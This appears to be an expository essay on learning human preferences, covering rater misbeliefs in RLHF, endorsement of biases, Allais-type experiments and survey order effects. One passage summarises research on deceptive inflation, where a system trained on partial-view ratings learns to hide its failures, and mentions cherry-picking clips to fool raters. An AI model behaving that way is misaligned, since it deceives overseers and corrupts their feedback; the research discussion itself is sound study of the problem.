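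Suppose the safe road is worth 0, and the cliff road is worth 1 if the car drives well afterwards and −1 if it doesn't. A rater who expects the car to fail 10% of the time values the cliff road at 0.8 and, with β = 1, prefers it 69% of the time. If the trained car actually fails 60% of the time, the cliff road is worth −0.2. A learner that ignores the rater's mistaken belief will train the car to use a road the rater would have rejected with better information. It may also conclude that the rater cares little about falling off cliffs, when the rater only trusted the car too much.

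Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage:

return after training ≥ best achievable return − δ / (1 − γ)

Here δ is the gap between the rater's estimate of an action's value and an accurate estimate, and γ is the discount factor. If δ is 2 and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 20. This limit is lower if the system rarely reaches the situation in question, and falls to 1 if the system spends 5% of its discounted time there. The proof covers single-step comparisons, noiseless answers and a system that can learn a separate action for every situation.

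The researchers extend the limit to several mistaken estimates by using the largest one as δ, but this seems too optimistic when two mistakes concern the same situation. If the best action is worth 2 and another is worth 0, a rater who underrates the best action by 1.1 and overrates the other by 1.1 will prefer the other. The system then loses 2 at that step, although neither estimate was off by more than 1.1.

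They then simulated raters on a 7-by-7 grid with a goal worth 200 points and two cliff squares that cost 200. The system took a random step with some probability, and the raters assumed a probability that might be wrong. The table gives the average return after training:

| Random steps the raters assumed | None in reality | 10% in reality | 30% in reality | 50% in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
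| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. When the system took random steps 10% of the time, though, raters who thought it was perfect trained it better than raters who knew the truth. At 30%, accurate beliefs were only slightly better than assuming perfection.

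Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real raters behave this way by asking 259 people to judge a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed two legal ways to drive the same route, one faster and one more cautious.

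After removing people who failed attention checks and balancing the groups, the researchers had 46 people in each group. They analysed only answers given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect was small. Ignoring ties, a random member of the crash group would be more cautious than a random member of the safe-car group about two times in three. The group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either of the others.

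This is good evidence that the videos changed people's answers, but weaker evidence that they changed people's beliefs about the car. Watching a crash might make anyone more cautious about driving in general. The researchers partly addressed this by asking people, right after the video, which skills the car should learn. GPT-4 scored these responses for how safe they made the car sound, and the crash group's scores were lower. That suggests a change in beliefs, but doesn't rule out a change in caution too. The researchers also didn't train a car on people's answers, so the study can't show that better-informed raters would have produced a better driver.

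Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of what the current system does, and updating the sample during training. They distinguish this from choosing clips to push raters towards a particular answer. By choosing clips that hide its system's failures, a company could get the approval it wants without changing the system.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

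A rater may also be wrong about what the system has already done. Lang, Foote and colleagues studied this in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). One of them, Scott Emmons, explained the problem in episode 33 of the podcast AXRP with stories about cleaning the house as a child. His parents wanted a clean house, but he wanted to go out and play, and they saw only some of what he did.

He could sweep the dirt under the couch, which makes the house look cleaner than it is. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. Or he could clean properly but carry the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents see him working. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, because his parents get a more accurate picture but wouldn't think it worth the extra time and the interruptions to their television.

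Some invented numbers show why RLHF encourages both:

| What the cleaner does | True value to the parents | How good it looks to them | Parents' error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans by the quickest route | 10 | 8 | Underestimate by 2 |
| Sweeps dirt under the couch | 4 | 9 | Overestimate by 5 |
| Cleans, with detours through the living room | 9 | 9 | None |

A system trained on the parents' ratings will choose one of the lower two rows, because it learns to maximise the third column. Lang and colleagues proved that if a system is the best possible by the raters' estimates but not by their true preferences, it must be doing at least one of these two things. A system's estimated value equals its true value, plus any overestimate, minus any underestimate. The trained system looks at least as good as the truly best one but is worth less, so the raters must be overestimating it more, or underestimating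 it less, than they do the best one.

The formal definition of deceptive inflation requires that raters overestimate the system more than they would the truly best system, and that it looks better to them than the best system does. It doesn't require an intention to deceive. Emmons told Filan that the definition deliberately leaves out what the system knows about the rater, since trial and error can produce the behavior without that knowledge. Filan pointed out the odd consequence that if the truly best system happened to teach the rater many facts that are hard to convey, a more ordinary system that left the rater with a larger overestimate could count as deceptive. He also saw an advantage in overjustification, since someone who worries about hidden failures may find it worthwhile to have a system that shows its work.

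A learner could try to correct the ratings by modelling what raters believe about the parts they can't see. Suppose a camera shows only the open floor. A clean room is worth 10 to the raters, and a room with dirt under the couch is worth 4, but both look the same on camera. A rater who is 90% sure that the room is clean will score it 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4. One who is 50% sure will score it 7. If the learner knows how sure each rater is and that they value clean rooms equally, it can work backwards from the two scores to 10 and 4. If it doesn't know, it faces the same problem as with Nadia and Owen, because a low score could come from a suspicious rater or from one who cares less about clean rooms.

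### People who are still finding out what they like

Sometimes the missing information is about the person's own tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives the example of someone who watches films in several genres before discovering that they like thrillers best. Their early choices of westerns and comedies were a sensible way to find out, not slips or biases. But a recommender that gives every choice equal weight will overestimate how much this person likes westerns.

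How much the recommender can learn depends on how the person chooses. The paper first considers a *no-regret learner*, a person whose average loss per choice, compared with always picking the best option, shrinks towards zero. For example, if rewards run from 0 to 1 and the total loss grows with the square root of the number of choices, the person could lose 10 units over the first 100 films (0.1 per film) and 100 units over the first 10,000 (0.01 per film).

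For such a person, suggesting whatever they watched last works well. The recommender's total loss is at most the person's own loss plus 1, because it repeats their choices one step late. However, the paper proves that no method is guaranteed to recover the whole reward function. Once the person watches only thrillers, their choices don't show whether they prefer comedies or westerns, so the recommender has no basis for choosing between those two on a night when no thriller is available.

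The paper also considers a person who keeps choosing noisily even as their knowledge of their own tastes improves. Suppose they settle into watching thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and westerns 10%. With β = 1, thrillers are worth about 1.25 units more than comedies, and comedies 0.69 more than westerns. The paper proves that a recommender can recover the rewards from these proportions, given β and the sum of all the rewards. The early experiments matter less as the person makes more choices.

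These guarantees assume that the person's tastes are fixed and that only their knowledge of them changes. If watching thrillers makes somebody enjoy thrillers more, there is no fixed reward function to discover. A recommender that suggests only thrillers after the person enjoys three of them may also keep the person from finding out that they would have loved westerns, and their later choices will seem to confirm that they prefer thrillers.

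### Giving people information or telling them how to judge

A designer can try to get raters to choose the way the preference model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of doing this. People learned a driving game in which they lost 1 point for each move, gained 1 for each coin and gained 50 for reaching the goal, and then compared short clips of the game.

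Ranking the same pair of clips by partial return and by regret can produce opposite results. Suppose a vehicle starts ten moves from the goal. In one clip it drives three moves towards the goal and collects nothing, for a partial return of −3. In the other it drives three moves away and picks up a coin, for −2. The coin clip's partial return is 1 point higher, so a rater with β = 1 who judges by partial return picks it 73% of the time. But the vehicle in that clip ends 13 moves from the goal and can finish with at most 35 points, compared with 40 for the other. A rater with the same β who judges by regret picks the clip with no coin more than 99% of the time.

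In the first experiment, the researchers showed 64 people each clip's partial return and 65 people its regret, while 50 saw neither. They didn't tell anyone to use the numbers. Seeing either number moved people's answers significantly closer to the model based on that number. This was a proof of concept, since a designer who could calculate those numbers would already know the reward function.

The second experiment taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and use it to choose, with practice and feedback. With ten people in each group, the training again brought answers significantly closer to the model based on that quantity. The third experiment, with nine people in each group, changed only the question. Some people saw "Which path do you prefer?", while others saw a question about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". Asking about outcomes moved answers slightly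 but significantly towards partial return. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect on how well regret predicted the answers.

When people's choices matched the preference model more closely, the learned reward functions weren't always better. Training people to use regret led to reward functions that more often produced near-optimal driving, while training them to use partial return led to comparatively poor ones, even when the learner correctly assumed people were using it. A rater who has learned to ignore everything after a clip ends may answer very consistently and still leave out what the learner most needs to know.

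Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods don't seek to change what people want, only how they express it. That distinction was easy to keep in these experiments because the researchers had assigned the goal and taught everyone the scoring rules. For someone who wants the highest final score, seeing a clip's regret supplies missing information, much as a certificate does for Nadia. They don't have to calculate the regret themselves, and they can still ignore it.

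Teaching people to choose by that number is different, because it tells them what should count. People also moved towards whichever measure they saw, partial return or regret, although the scoring rules were the same. The researchers argue that the effects didn't come simply from a better understanding of those rules. If so, people can take even an unexplained number on the screen as a hint about how to judge.

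Outside a game, nobody can assign people a goal. A passenger may dislike a fast but well-judged overtake because it is frightening. If a designer shows the passenger clips of two rides and asks which shows better decision-making, the passenger may choose the one with the overtake, and the learner will record a preference for rides the passenger doesn't enjoy. The designer can instead explain how safe each ride is and then ask which one the passenger would rather take. This corrects any false belief about the danger and still takes the passenger's fear into account.

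## Biases that people keep or give up once they are explained

Some biases persist even when a person has all the facts. A shopper may know exactly what is in a £1 chocolate bar and a £3 one, yet buy the £3 bar only when it sits beside a sign for a £40 gift box. An assistant can describe this pattern and ask whether the shopper wants it to continue. If the shopper is annoyed and asks for the £1 bar from now on, the sign was causing mistakes. If they say the sign puts them in the mood for a treat, the pattern is an endorsed bias, and the assistant should keep ordering the £3 bar when the sign is up.

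This endorsement test lets the person decide which biases are irrational, so the designer doesn't need a list of them. The test still makes the normative assumption that people's views after the explanation are a better guide to what they want than their choices before it.

### The pilot who flies faster to Wagner

Armstrong's example in *Goal completion* is a pilot who listens to opera while flying and unconsciously presses harder on the accelerator during Wagner's "Ride of the Valkyries". In the flight records, this looks like a taste for flying fast to Wagner. Armstrong supposes that the pilot would want to lose the habit if somebody pointed it out, so he classes it as a prejudice.

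He suggests an indirect test that doesn't mention the habit. While the pilot is planning a flight, the AI offers to reveal which music will play, perhaps for a small price. A pilot who likes flying fast to Wagner should want to know, because the music will affect the flight plan, while one who is unaware of the habit should see no use for the information.

The list's price has to be lower than its value to a pilot who loves flying fast to Wagner. Suppose Wagner plays on one flight in ten, and knowing in advance that it will play would save the pilot 5 points' worth of fuel. The list is then worth 0.5 points on average. If it costs 1 point, the pilot will turn it down, and the AI will mistake a preference for a prejudice.

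Wanting the list shows that the pilot knows about the pattern, but not that the pilot approves of it. Somebody with a known prejudice dislikes speeding up to Wagner but can't stop. They would also want the list, so that they could take Wagner off it.

| The pilot | Wants the music list? | When the AI explains the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Knows about the pattern and likes it | Yes, to plan the flight | Keeps it |
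| Knows about the pattern but can't stop | Yes, to remove Wagner | Rejects it |
| Doesn't know and would dislike it | No | Rejects it |
| Doesn't know and would like it | No | Keeps it |

The indirect test can't distinguish the last two pilots, so the AI eventually has to ask. But it can't rely on the answers alone, because, as Armstrong notes, people may forget some of their unwanted habits or describe them wrongly. The pilot might blame opera in general when only Wagner has the effect, and an AI that took this literally would remove Mozart and Verdi too. The AI should compare the pilot's speed during different pieces before changing the music.

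The pilot with the known prejudice is like the shopper who stays out of the confectionery aisle to avoid buying the £3 bar. The pilot already understands the habit, so explaining it again won't help. The AI can help by leaving Wagner off the list.

### Why second thoughts might count

Harry Frankfurt gave one reason for trusting what people say about their own desires. In his 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, he distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it, which he called a second-order desire. Two addicts may crave the same drug and take it equally often, but one is content with the craving while the other wishes it would lose its power. On Frankfurt's view, only the first addict identifies with the desire they act on. The pilots who know about the Wagner effect differ in the same way.

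The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is one more desire, so there must be some further reason for it to overrule the others. Someone raised to feel ashamed of pleasure might reject their own harmless enjoyment of fast flying, and a learner that deferred to the shame could make that person's life worse.

Richard Brandt proposed a different standard in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly considers all the relevant facts without anybody telling them what to value. If old advertisements made someone like the £3 bar, that liking might fade. If it didn't, Brandt would count it as rational.

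Frankfurt's and Brandt's standards can disagree about a bias that a person knows they have. If the pilot still has the urge to speed up after learning every fact about it, the urge passes Brandt's test but fails Frankfurt's, because the pilot disowns it. Brandt's test can also remove desires that weren't mistakes. Someone who watches enough vivid films about how cheese is made may stop enjoying cheese, but this doesn't show that they were wrong to enjoy it.

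No experiment can give people every relevant fact. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) instead assume that choices made after more deliberation and with fewer errors are closer to the ones that matter, though they acknowledge that this may not always hold. For example, an assistant might tell the shopper about the influence of the gift-box sign but not that the £3 bar contains better chocolate. The shopper would then know more but might still switch to the worse bar.

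### The Allais choices

Economists have tested second thoughts most thoroughly with a pair of choices devised by the French economist Maurice Allais in the early 1950s. Imagine a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of francs:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

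Many people choose A, which guarantees a fortune, over B. They then choose D over C, although D's chance of winning is one percentage point lower, because its prize is much larger.

This combination violates the sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage made part of his theory of rational choice. The principle says that people choosing between two options should ignore any event in which both have the same result. A pays the same as B on tickets 12 to 100, and C pays the same as D. On the remaining tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so anyone who chooses A should choose C.

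The algebra leads to the same conclusion. Let u(x) be how much the person values a prize of x. Someone who maximises expected value in these units prefers A to B if:

0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.01 × u(0)

The condition for preferring C to D is the same, so no values for the three prizes can explain choosing both A and D.

A value learner could treat choosing A and D as a mistake, or it could explain the choices by assuming that the person also wants something else. Suppose that winning nothing is worth 0, winning 100 million is worth 1 and winning 500 million is worth 1.3. A is then worth 1, B 1.02, C 0.11 and D 0.13, so the person should choose B and D. But suppose they would also lose 3 units if they turned down a certain fortune and won nothing. B would then be worth 0.99, so they should choose A. They should still choose D, because C doesn't offer a certain fortune and the value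 of D doesn't change. The endorsement test would have to determine whether the person's dread of turning down a fortune and winning nothing is part of what they want.

A person who admits to a mistake hasn't told the learner which choice was wrong, because they could satisfy the principle by choosing either A and C or B and D. The learner therefore has to let them choose again instead of correcting the choices itself.

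### What people do after hearing the argument

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky ran the classic test in 1974. They gave 29 people a version of the Allais choices, showed each person an argument against what they had chosen, and let them choose again. The most common pattern of choices still violated the independence principle. But the sample was small and nobody could win any money.

In the second experiment that Benjamin and colleagues describe, people read arguments for and against the principle before choosing. They rated the argument against it as more convincing, yet most of them followed the principle in the Allais problem. A learner that relied on their ratings would reach the opposite conclusion from one that relied on their choices.

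Economists at the University of Osnabrück repeated the first experiment in a study published in 2024, with 147 people and real money. Each person made 30 choices between gambles, including a pair like Allais's. People who had violated the principle then read Savage's argument for it, while people who had followed it read Allais's argument for violating it. Everyone made the two choices again:

| First choices | People | Followed the principle after the argument | Violated it after the argument |
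|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the principle | 87 | 54 | 33 |
| Violated the principle | 60 | 32 | 28 |

The share of people who violated the principle was about 41% both before and after the arguments, but 65 of the 147 had changed sides. At first, the violations were split fairly evenly between the pattern Allais predicted and its reverse. Afterwards, 50 people showed Allais's pattern and only 11 showed the reverse, for which nobody had offered an argument.

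A learner that corrected everyone who violated the principle would have overruled the 28 people who stood by their violations, while one that accepted every violation would have preserved choices that 32 people gave up after a short explanation. The 33 people who switched from following the principle to violating it are a further difficulty, because a designer would not normally think to ask people to defend choices that already follow it.

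### Endorsing a rule before choosing

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first showed 110 people, mostly students, a series of abstract rules for choosing between gambles. One was transitivity, under which someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Participants could either have each rule applied to a later choice or make that choice themselves, and the result could determine their pay.

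Participants accepted the six standard rules about 85% of the time. The researchers also offered the opposite of each rule to check whether participants would accept anything that looked official. They accepted those only about 10% of the time. Accepting a rule didn't make participants more likely to follow it when they chose between actual gambles. When participants' choices broke a rule they had accepted, the researchers showed them the rule and the choices and let them change the choices, drop the rule or leave the conflict as it was.

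| Rule | Violations | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules | 468 | 37% | 13% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 41% | 0% | 55% |
| Independence | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% |
| All six opposite rules | 124 | 33% | 35% | 20% |

In the remaining cases, people did something else, such as switching to other choices that still broke the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47% as mistaken choices, because people gave them up once they saw the conflict. The 37% are harder to classify, because these people wanted both the rule and the choices that broke it. They may have been tired, or they may accept a rule in general while making exceptions to it. A learner shouldn't force such answers to count as either mistakes or preferences.

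The results also vary from rule to rule. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and compared how often people changed their choices to fit each standard rule and its opposite. The standard rule had a clear advantage in only two of the six cases. One was transitivity, and the other was the rule that someone who picks A from A, B and C should still pick A when C is unavailable. A new online experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second of these, with smaller effects.

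For the other four rules, the lack of a clear difference is weak evidence that none exists. For example, people had violated the opposite of branch independence only eight times. Bayle and colleagues suggest that some rules are harder to apply, particularly those that involve mixtures of gambles. People may leave a violation alone because they don't recognise it even after somebody points it out.

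### Seeing the same choice twice

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make imaginary retirement investments and presented the same investments in several ways. One version showed a 50% chance of reaching a second 50–50 gamble. Another showed the final outcomes with their overall probabilities, such as 25%. If a student chose differently in the two versions, the researchers displayed both choices and asked whether it made sense for them to differ, without using abstract rules or arguments.

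The researchers invited some of the students back two to four weeks later, and 237 returned. At the start, these students chose inconsistently in 22.4% of the cases where they could have. By the end of the second session, they did so in 8.4%. Intransitive patterns, in which a student preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, fell from 38.1% to 5.3% of the possible cases.

One inconsistency didn't decline. Students sometimes chose differently in the same decision depending on whether they had first turned down a safe investment or had never been offered one. This happened in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. Some students apparently thought the safe investment should still matter, even though it was no longer available. The other inconsistencies look more like errors of calculation or attention, which people were happy to correct.

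### Does the procedure explain the disagreement?

Whether people endorse a rule in advance or hear an argument for it afterwards doesn't seem enough to explain whether they revise their choices or defend them. Branch independence is the rule closest to the sure-thing principle. It requires that changing an outcome shared by two gambles doesn't change the choice between them. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, 12 of the 22 people (55%) who accepted this rule and then broke it changed their choices to fit. In the Osnabrück experiment, 32 of the 60 people (53%) who broke the sure-thing principle changed theirs to fit. These rates are almost identical, although 22 people is a very small sample.

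The two experiments differ more in how they treated people who had followed the rule. The Osnabrück researchers gave them a reason to break it, and many did. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave them no chance to revise their choices, so their experiment couldn't show whether these people would have broken the rule too.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) modified Nielsen and Rehbeck's procedure to address such concerns in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*. They left out the opposite rules, because these might have made the standard ones look good by comparison, and called the rules "choice assistants". They let everyone revise all their choices, including people who had followed every rule. In their main experiment, 237 people accepted the four standard rules 61% of the time on average.

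The researchers also displayed the gambles in a way that showed why somebody might want to break a rule. In one pair, the first gamble offers a 20% chance of €30, a 42% chance of €9 and a 38% chance of nothing. The second offers a 20% chance of €30, a 38% chance of €9 and a 42% chance of nothing. The first has better odds, but the same random number determines both results. On 20 of the 100 numbers, the first pays nothing while the second pays €30. Somebody who hates missing out on a prize could reasonably choose the second.

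Herweg and colleagues called a violation intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and breaking it. They called it a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and changed their choices to follow it. About 70% of the violations that fit one of these definitions were intentional. The display that linked the gambles number by number mainly affected the rule about better odds, which nobody broke when the display made the odds easy to compare. Removing the display made little difference to the three rules that people broke even with it.

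Excluding people who hadn't accepted a rule at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, mattered much more. It lowered the intentional share by about 30 percentage points for every rule, including from 91% to 63% for branch independence and from 45% to 13% for the rule about better odds.

Both ways of counting can bias the result. Excluding people who reject a rule from the outset removes those most likely to break it on purpose. But some people may decline a choice assistant because they like making their own decisions, not because they disagree with the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that people who expect to follow a rule anyway have little reason to hand the choice over to it. In about seven in ten of the cases that Herweg and colleagues called intentional, the person had declined the rule at the start and never changed their mind. Some of these people may have made a mistake and lost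 interest before correcting it.

The disagreement therefore comes partly from the procedure, mainly from who gets the chance to revise and whose answers count, and partly from the choice of rule. This leaves little support for treating all violations as mistakes or all of them as preferences, so an assistant needs to ask about the particular pattern and person.

### Annotators who explain their labels

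People who build training data face a similar problem when annotators disagree. In one common task, annotators read two sentences and decide whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or does neither. Suppose the first sentence is "A man is holding a guitar on a stage" and the second is "A musician is performing." One annotator may answer "true", while another answers "neither" because the man could be a technician setting up. Both answers are reasonable. But an annotator who misreads "guitar" and answers "false" has made an error.

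*VariErr NLI* (2024), by Leon Weber-Genzel, Siyao Peng and colleagues, separates labelling errors from legitimate variation by asking annotators for reasons. Annotators relabelled 500 items and wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels. In a second round, they judged whether the explanations, including their own, made sense, giving 7,732 judgements, or four per explanation. A label counts as an error if the annotators who chose it no longer accept any of their own explanations for it. If an item has different labels and the annotators who chose each one still accept an explanation they gave for it, the disagreement counts as legitimate variation.

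In this endorsement test, people supply the explanations themselves, so they have less reason to defer to a researcher. The test can still miss errors that people are keen to defend. Other annotators' judgements can help catch these errors, but if those judgements were final, a majority could dismiss an unusual but reasonable reading.

*EVADE* (2025) uses language models for both rounds, first to write explanations for the possible labels and then to judge them. Removing the errors the models found improved a system trained on the data more than removing the errors people had found. Using models this way saves a lot of human work, but the result doesn't show that the annotators would take back the labels the models rejected. When the labels record what people want, a model's judgments can help choose which ones to ask people about, but they can't replace people's answers.

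### Other reasons for changing an answer

People may revise a choice because they think the researcher wants them to. This was a particular risk in a 1968 experiment in which Kenneth MacCrimmon discussed the rules of decision theory with business executives for about half an hour and then let them change their choices. Most of their final choices followed the rules, but he may have unintentionally steered the executives toward them.

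In one of several later controls, Benjamin and colleagues asked students to reconsider some pairs of choices that were already consistent. Students made these pairs inconsistent only 1.9% of the time, but made inconsistent pairs consistent 46% of the time. This rules out that students changed their answers whenever somebody questioned them. They may still have been deferring to the researchers, because a student who guesses that researchers approve of consistency has no reason to change a consistent pair.

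If people in the Osnabrück experiment had switched only out of deference, both arguments should have persuaded them equally often. Savage's argument persuaded 53% of its readers and Allais's persuaded 36%, so the content of the arguments made a difference, although some people in both groups may still have switched to please the experimenters. Another experiment of this kind compared people who read only the opposing argument with people who read both, and found no difference in how often they switched.

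The online version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment tested 500 people on independence, the rule that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble shouldn't change which one a person prefers. People changed their choices to fit this rule in 31% of violations, the same rate at which they changed them to fit the opposite rule, which makes little sense. A wish to be consistent with their own earlier answer, or inattention, could therefore explain the revisions as well as insight into the rule could.

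People who scored below average on a test of careful reasoning changed their choices in 36% of violations of independence and dropped the rule in 17%. Those who scored above average changed their choices 27% of the time and dropped the rule 30% of the time. If people changed their choices only because they understood the rule better, the careful reasoners should have done so more often. Less careful reasoners may use a rule as a convenient way to settle a difficult choice.

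One response is to give more weight to people who clearly understand the issue. In an experiment that Benjamin and colleagues describe, people learned three rules for the Allais problem, including independence and a rule based on Allais's reasoning. Among those who understood all three, the largest group made choices that fitted the Allais pattern, so misunderstanding can't explain all the violations of independence. Mongin (2019) discusses experiments that followers of Allais ran in the 1970s, and proposes using people's reflective judgements to identify a rational subgroup, then giving some authority to the rules its members endorse. But deciding which judgements show that a person is rational requires another normative assumption.

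People may revise their answers just to be consistent, without getting any closer to what they want. If so, they might settle on one consistent set of choices this month and a different set the next. Benjamin and colleagues checked this by comparing students' choices across the two sessions. Initial choices matched 68.1% of the time and final choices 72.2%, so reconsidering brought students only slightly closer to a stable set of preferences.

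A person who keeps a bias may also be rationalising. The shopper who says the gift-box sign puts them in the mood for a treat might have made up this reason on the spot. Paying people according to their revised choices, as several of these experiments did, makes it more costly to defend a choice they don't want. An assistant can also test whether the reason applies elsewhere. If the sign makes the shopper want a treat, a picture of the gift box without a price should have a similar effect. If only the £40 has an effect, the explanation is probably wrong, though the shopper may still decide to keep the habit.

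The hardest possibility to rule out is that the explanation creates the preference it seems to reveal. When the Cornell students made their choices consistent and were asked why, they said in 45.7% of their answers that they had made a mistake the first time. In another 38.4%, they chose "Answering all of these questions made me change what I want". Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the rule, reasoning that thinking about the questions helped students understand their own preferences. Taken literally, though, the second answer describes a new preference, so the earlier choice may have been right for the student at the time.

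Asking again later can help distinguish mistakes from preferences. The average number of intransitive patterns per student fell from 1.1 to 0.1 over the first session but was back up to 0.8 at the start of the second. Students may have kept the same preferences and repeated the same errors when they saw the choices separately again. Or the first session may have produced a wish for consistency that mostly faded within weeks. To test which explanation is right, an assistant could wait a few weeks and show the person their original and revised choices side by side, without repeating the explanation or saying which came first. Someone who had corrected a real mistake should still prefer the revised choice.

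## Judgements that depend on which explanation comes first

Before an assistant can ask somebody to endorse or reject a habit, it has to explain it, and there may be several true explanations. Suppose Ruth always buys a £3 chocolate bar rather than a £1 one. Her parents gave her the £3 bar every birthday, and the maker's advertisements taught the whole family to associate it with wealth. If the assistant mentions the birthdays and then the advertisements, Ruth thinks of the bar as a family tradition and wants to keep buying it. If it mentions the advertisements first, she feels manipulated, sees the birthday gifts as further proof that the campaign worked, and asks for the £1 bar instead.

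Ruth endorses a choice if she hears explanation X before explanation Y, but rejects it if she hears Y first. Both explanations are true, and she ends up knowing the same facts either way, so the assistant can't resolve the conflict by correcting a false belief. The endorsement test would classify her habit as an endorsed bias after one conversation and as an unendorsed preference after the other, and it has no rule for choosing between the conversations. Putting both explanations on one screen doesn't help much, because she will still read one of them first.

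The assistant would also struggle to discover the problem. Ruth can't unhear an explanation, so nobody can try the other order on her from the same starting point. Even if somebody could, different verdicts wouldn't prove that the order mattered, because a person who answered at random would also give different verdicts half the time. Researchers therefore divide people randomly into two groups and give each group a different order. If the groups are large, a clear difference between their verdicts is unlikely to be chance. The size of that difference is the minimum share of people whose answers depend on the order, but it doesn't show who those people are.

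### Communist and American reporters

In 1948, pollsters asked Americans whether their country should admit communist reporters and let them report home freely. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) reports that 37% agreed when this question came first, and 73% agreed when it followed a question about whether a communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. Armstrong adds that support for American reporters in Russia was 90% when that question came first and 66% when it came second. Armstrong and *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) both give the 37% figure as 36%, probably because of rounding, and date the survey to 1950, when Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published it.

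Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig suggested in 1983 that the second question in such a pair brings a norm of even-handedness to mind. People find it awkward to refuse Russian reporters a right they have just claimed for American ones, or to claim it for Americans after refusing it to Russians. If so, the shift comes at least partly from a principle, and a learner that treated it as an error would discard something people care about.

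A repeat of the experiment in 1980 supports this reading. The effect was smaller, but Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, published the answers to one question broken down by the answers to the other, which makes it possible to work out how many people treated the two groups alike. (The column headings in Smith's table are the wrong way round, judging by the accompanying text.)

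| Which reporters people would admit | Communist question first (174 people) | American question first (170 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 57% | 74% |
| Neither | 33% | 14% |
| Only the Americans | 9% | 9% |
| Only the communists | 1% | 3% |

When asked about communist reporters first, 57% of people would admit them, and when asked about American reporters first, 83% would admit them. If the order had not affected their answers, at least a quarter of people would have treated the two groups differently, but only about one in ten did. The order mostly determined whether people would admit both groups or neither.

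So the principle holds in both orders, but it doesn't determine whether to admit the reporters. A learner that respects even-handedness can conclude that these people want the same rule for both sides, but it still has to find out which rule.

Under Schuman and Ludwig's explanation, as Stark and colleagues spell out, the effect should appear only when people accept the norm, favour one of the two groups, and don't think of the norm until the second question. Stark and colleagues tested this with questions about whether businesses and labour unions should be allowed to fund political campaigns. In 1947, asking about unions first had raised support for business contributions from about 14% to 24%. Between 2013 and 2015, it raised support by about 4 to 6 percentage points in the four countries where people clearly favoured unions: the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.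 Education made no difference to the size of the effect, which counts against the idea that only people who think less carefully are prone to it.

Many questions show no order effect. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, noted that researchers had often looked for one and found nothing, even with closely related questions. *Question order effects*, an experiment with a German online panel, found that order was only a minor threat to answers about political solidarity with Germany and Europe. Where an effect does appear, a survey can't show which order gives the right answer. Kalton and Schuman point out that researchers have no outside record to check an opinion against, whereas they can check a reported wage against a payslip.

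### How one answer changes the next

Order effects don't all go in the same direction, so a learner can't remove them with a standard correction. *The cost of asking* (White, Pothos and Jarrett, 2020) describes a Gallup poll in which 50% of people called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 68% called Al Gore honest when asked about him first. When each man came second, Clinton's figure rose to 57% and Gore's fell to 60%. Answering about one man first moved the answers about the other closer to those about the first, which shrank the gap from 18 points to 3.

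White and colleagues studied how giving one answer can push the next one further from it. In their earlier experiments, people saw pairs of items, such as smartphone advertisements or celebrities' faces, with one appealing item and one unappealing one. They always rated the second item but only sometimes rated the first. When the appealing item came first, people judged the unappealing one more harshly if they had rated the first item than if they had only looked at it. When the unappealing item came first, rating it made them judge the appealing one more favourably. The researchers then found the same pattern in a workplace opinion survey of 868 people from 84 organisations.

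This affects any learner that collects ratings one after another, because asking for one rating changes the next. A question can also draw people's attention to whatever it mentions, as when the robot told people which feature to focus on.

Order may change how much an issue matters to someone more than it changes their view of it. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) describes a survey method that estimates the two effects separately. Asking question 1 first lowered answers to question 2 by about half a point and raised the share of importance people gave to question 1 by about 0.08. The paper concludes that order changed answers mainly by changing importance. But the estimated ideal answer to question 2 also fell by 0.28 points, so the method doesn't completely separate importance from views.

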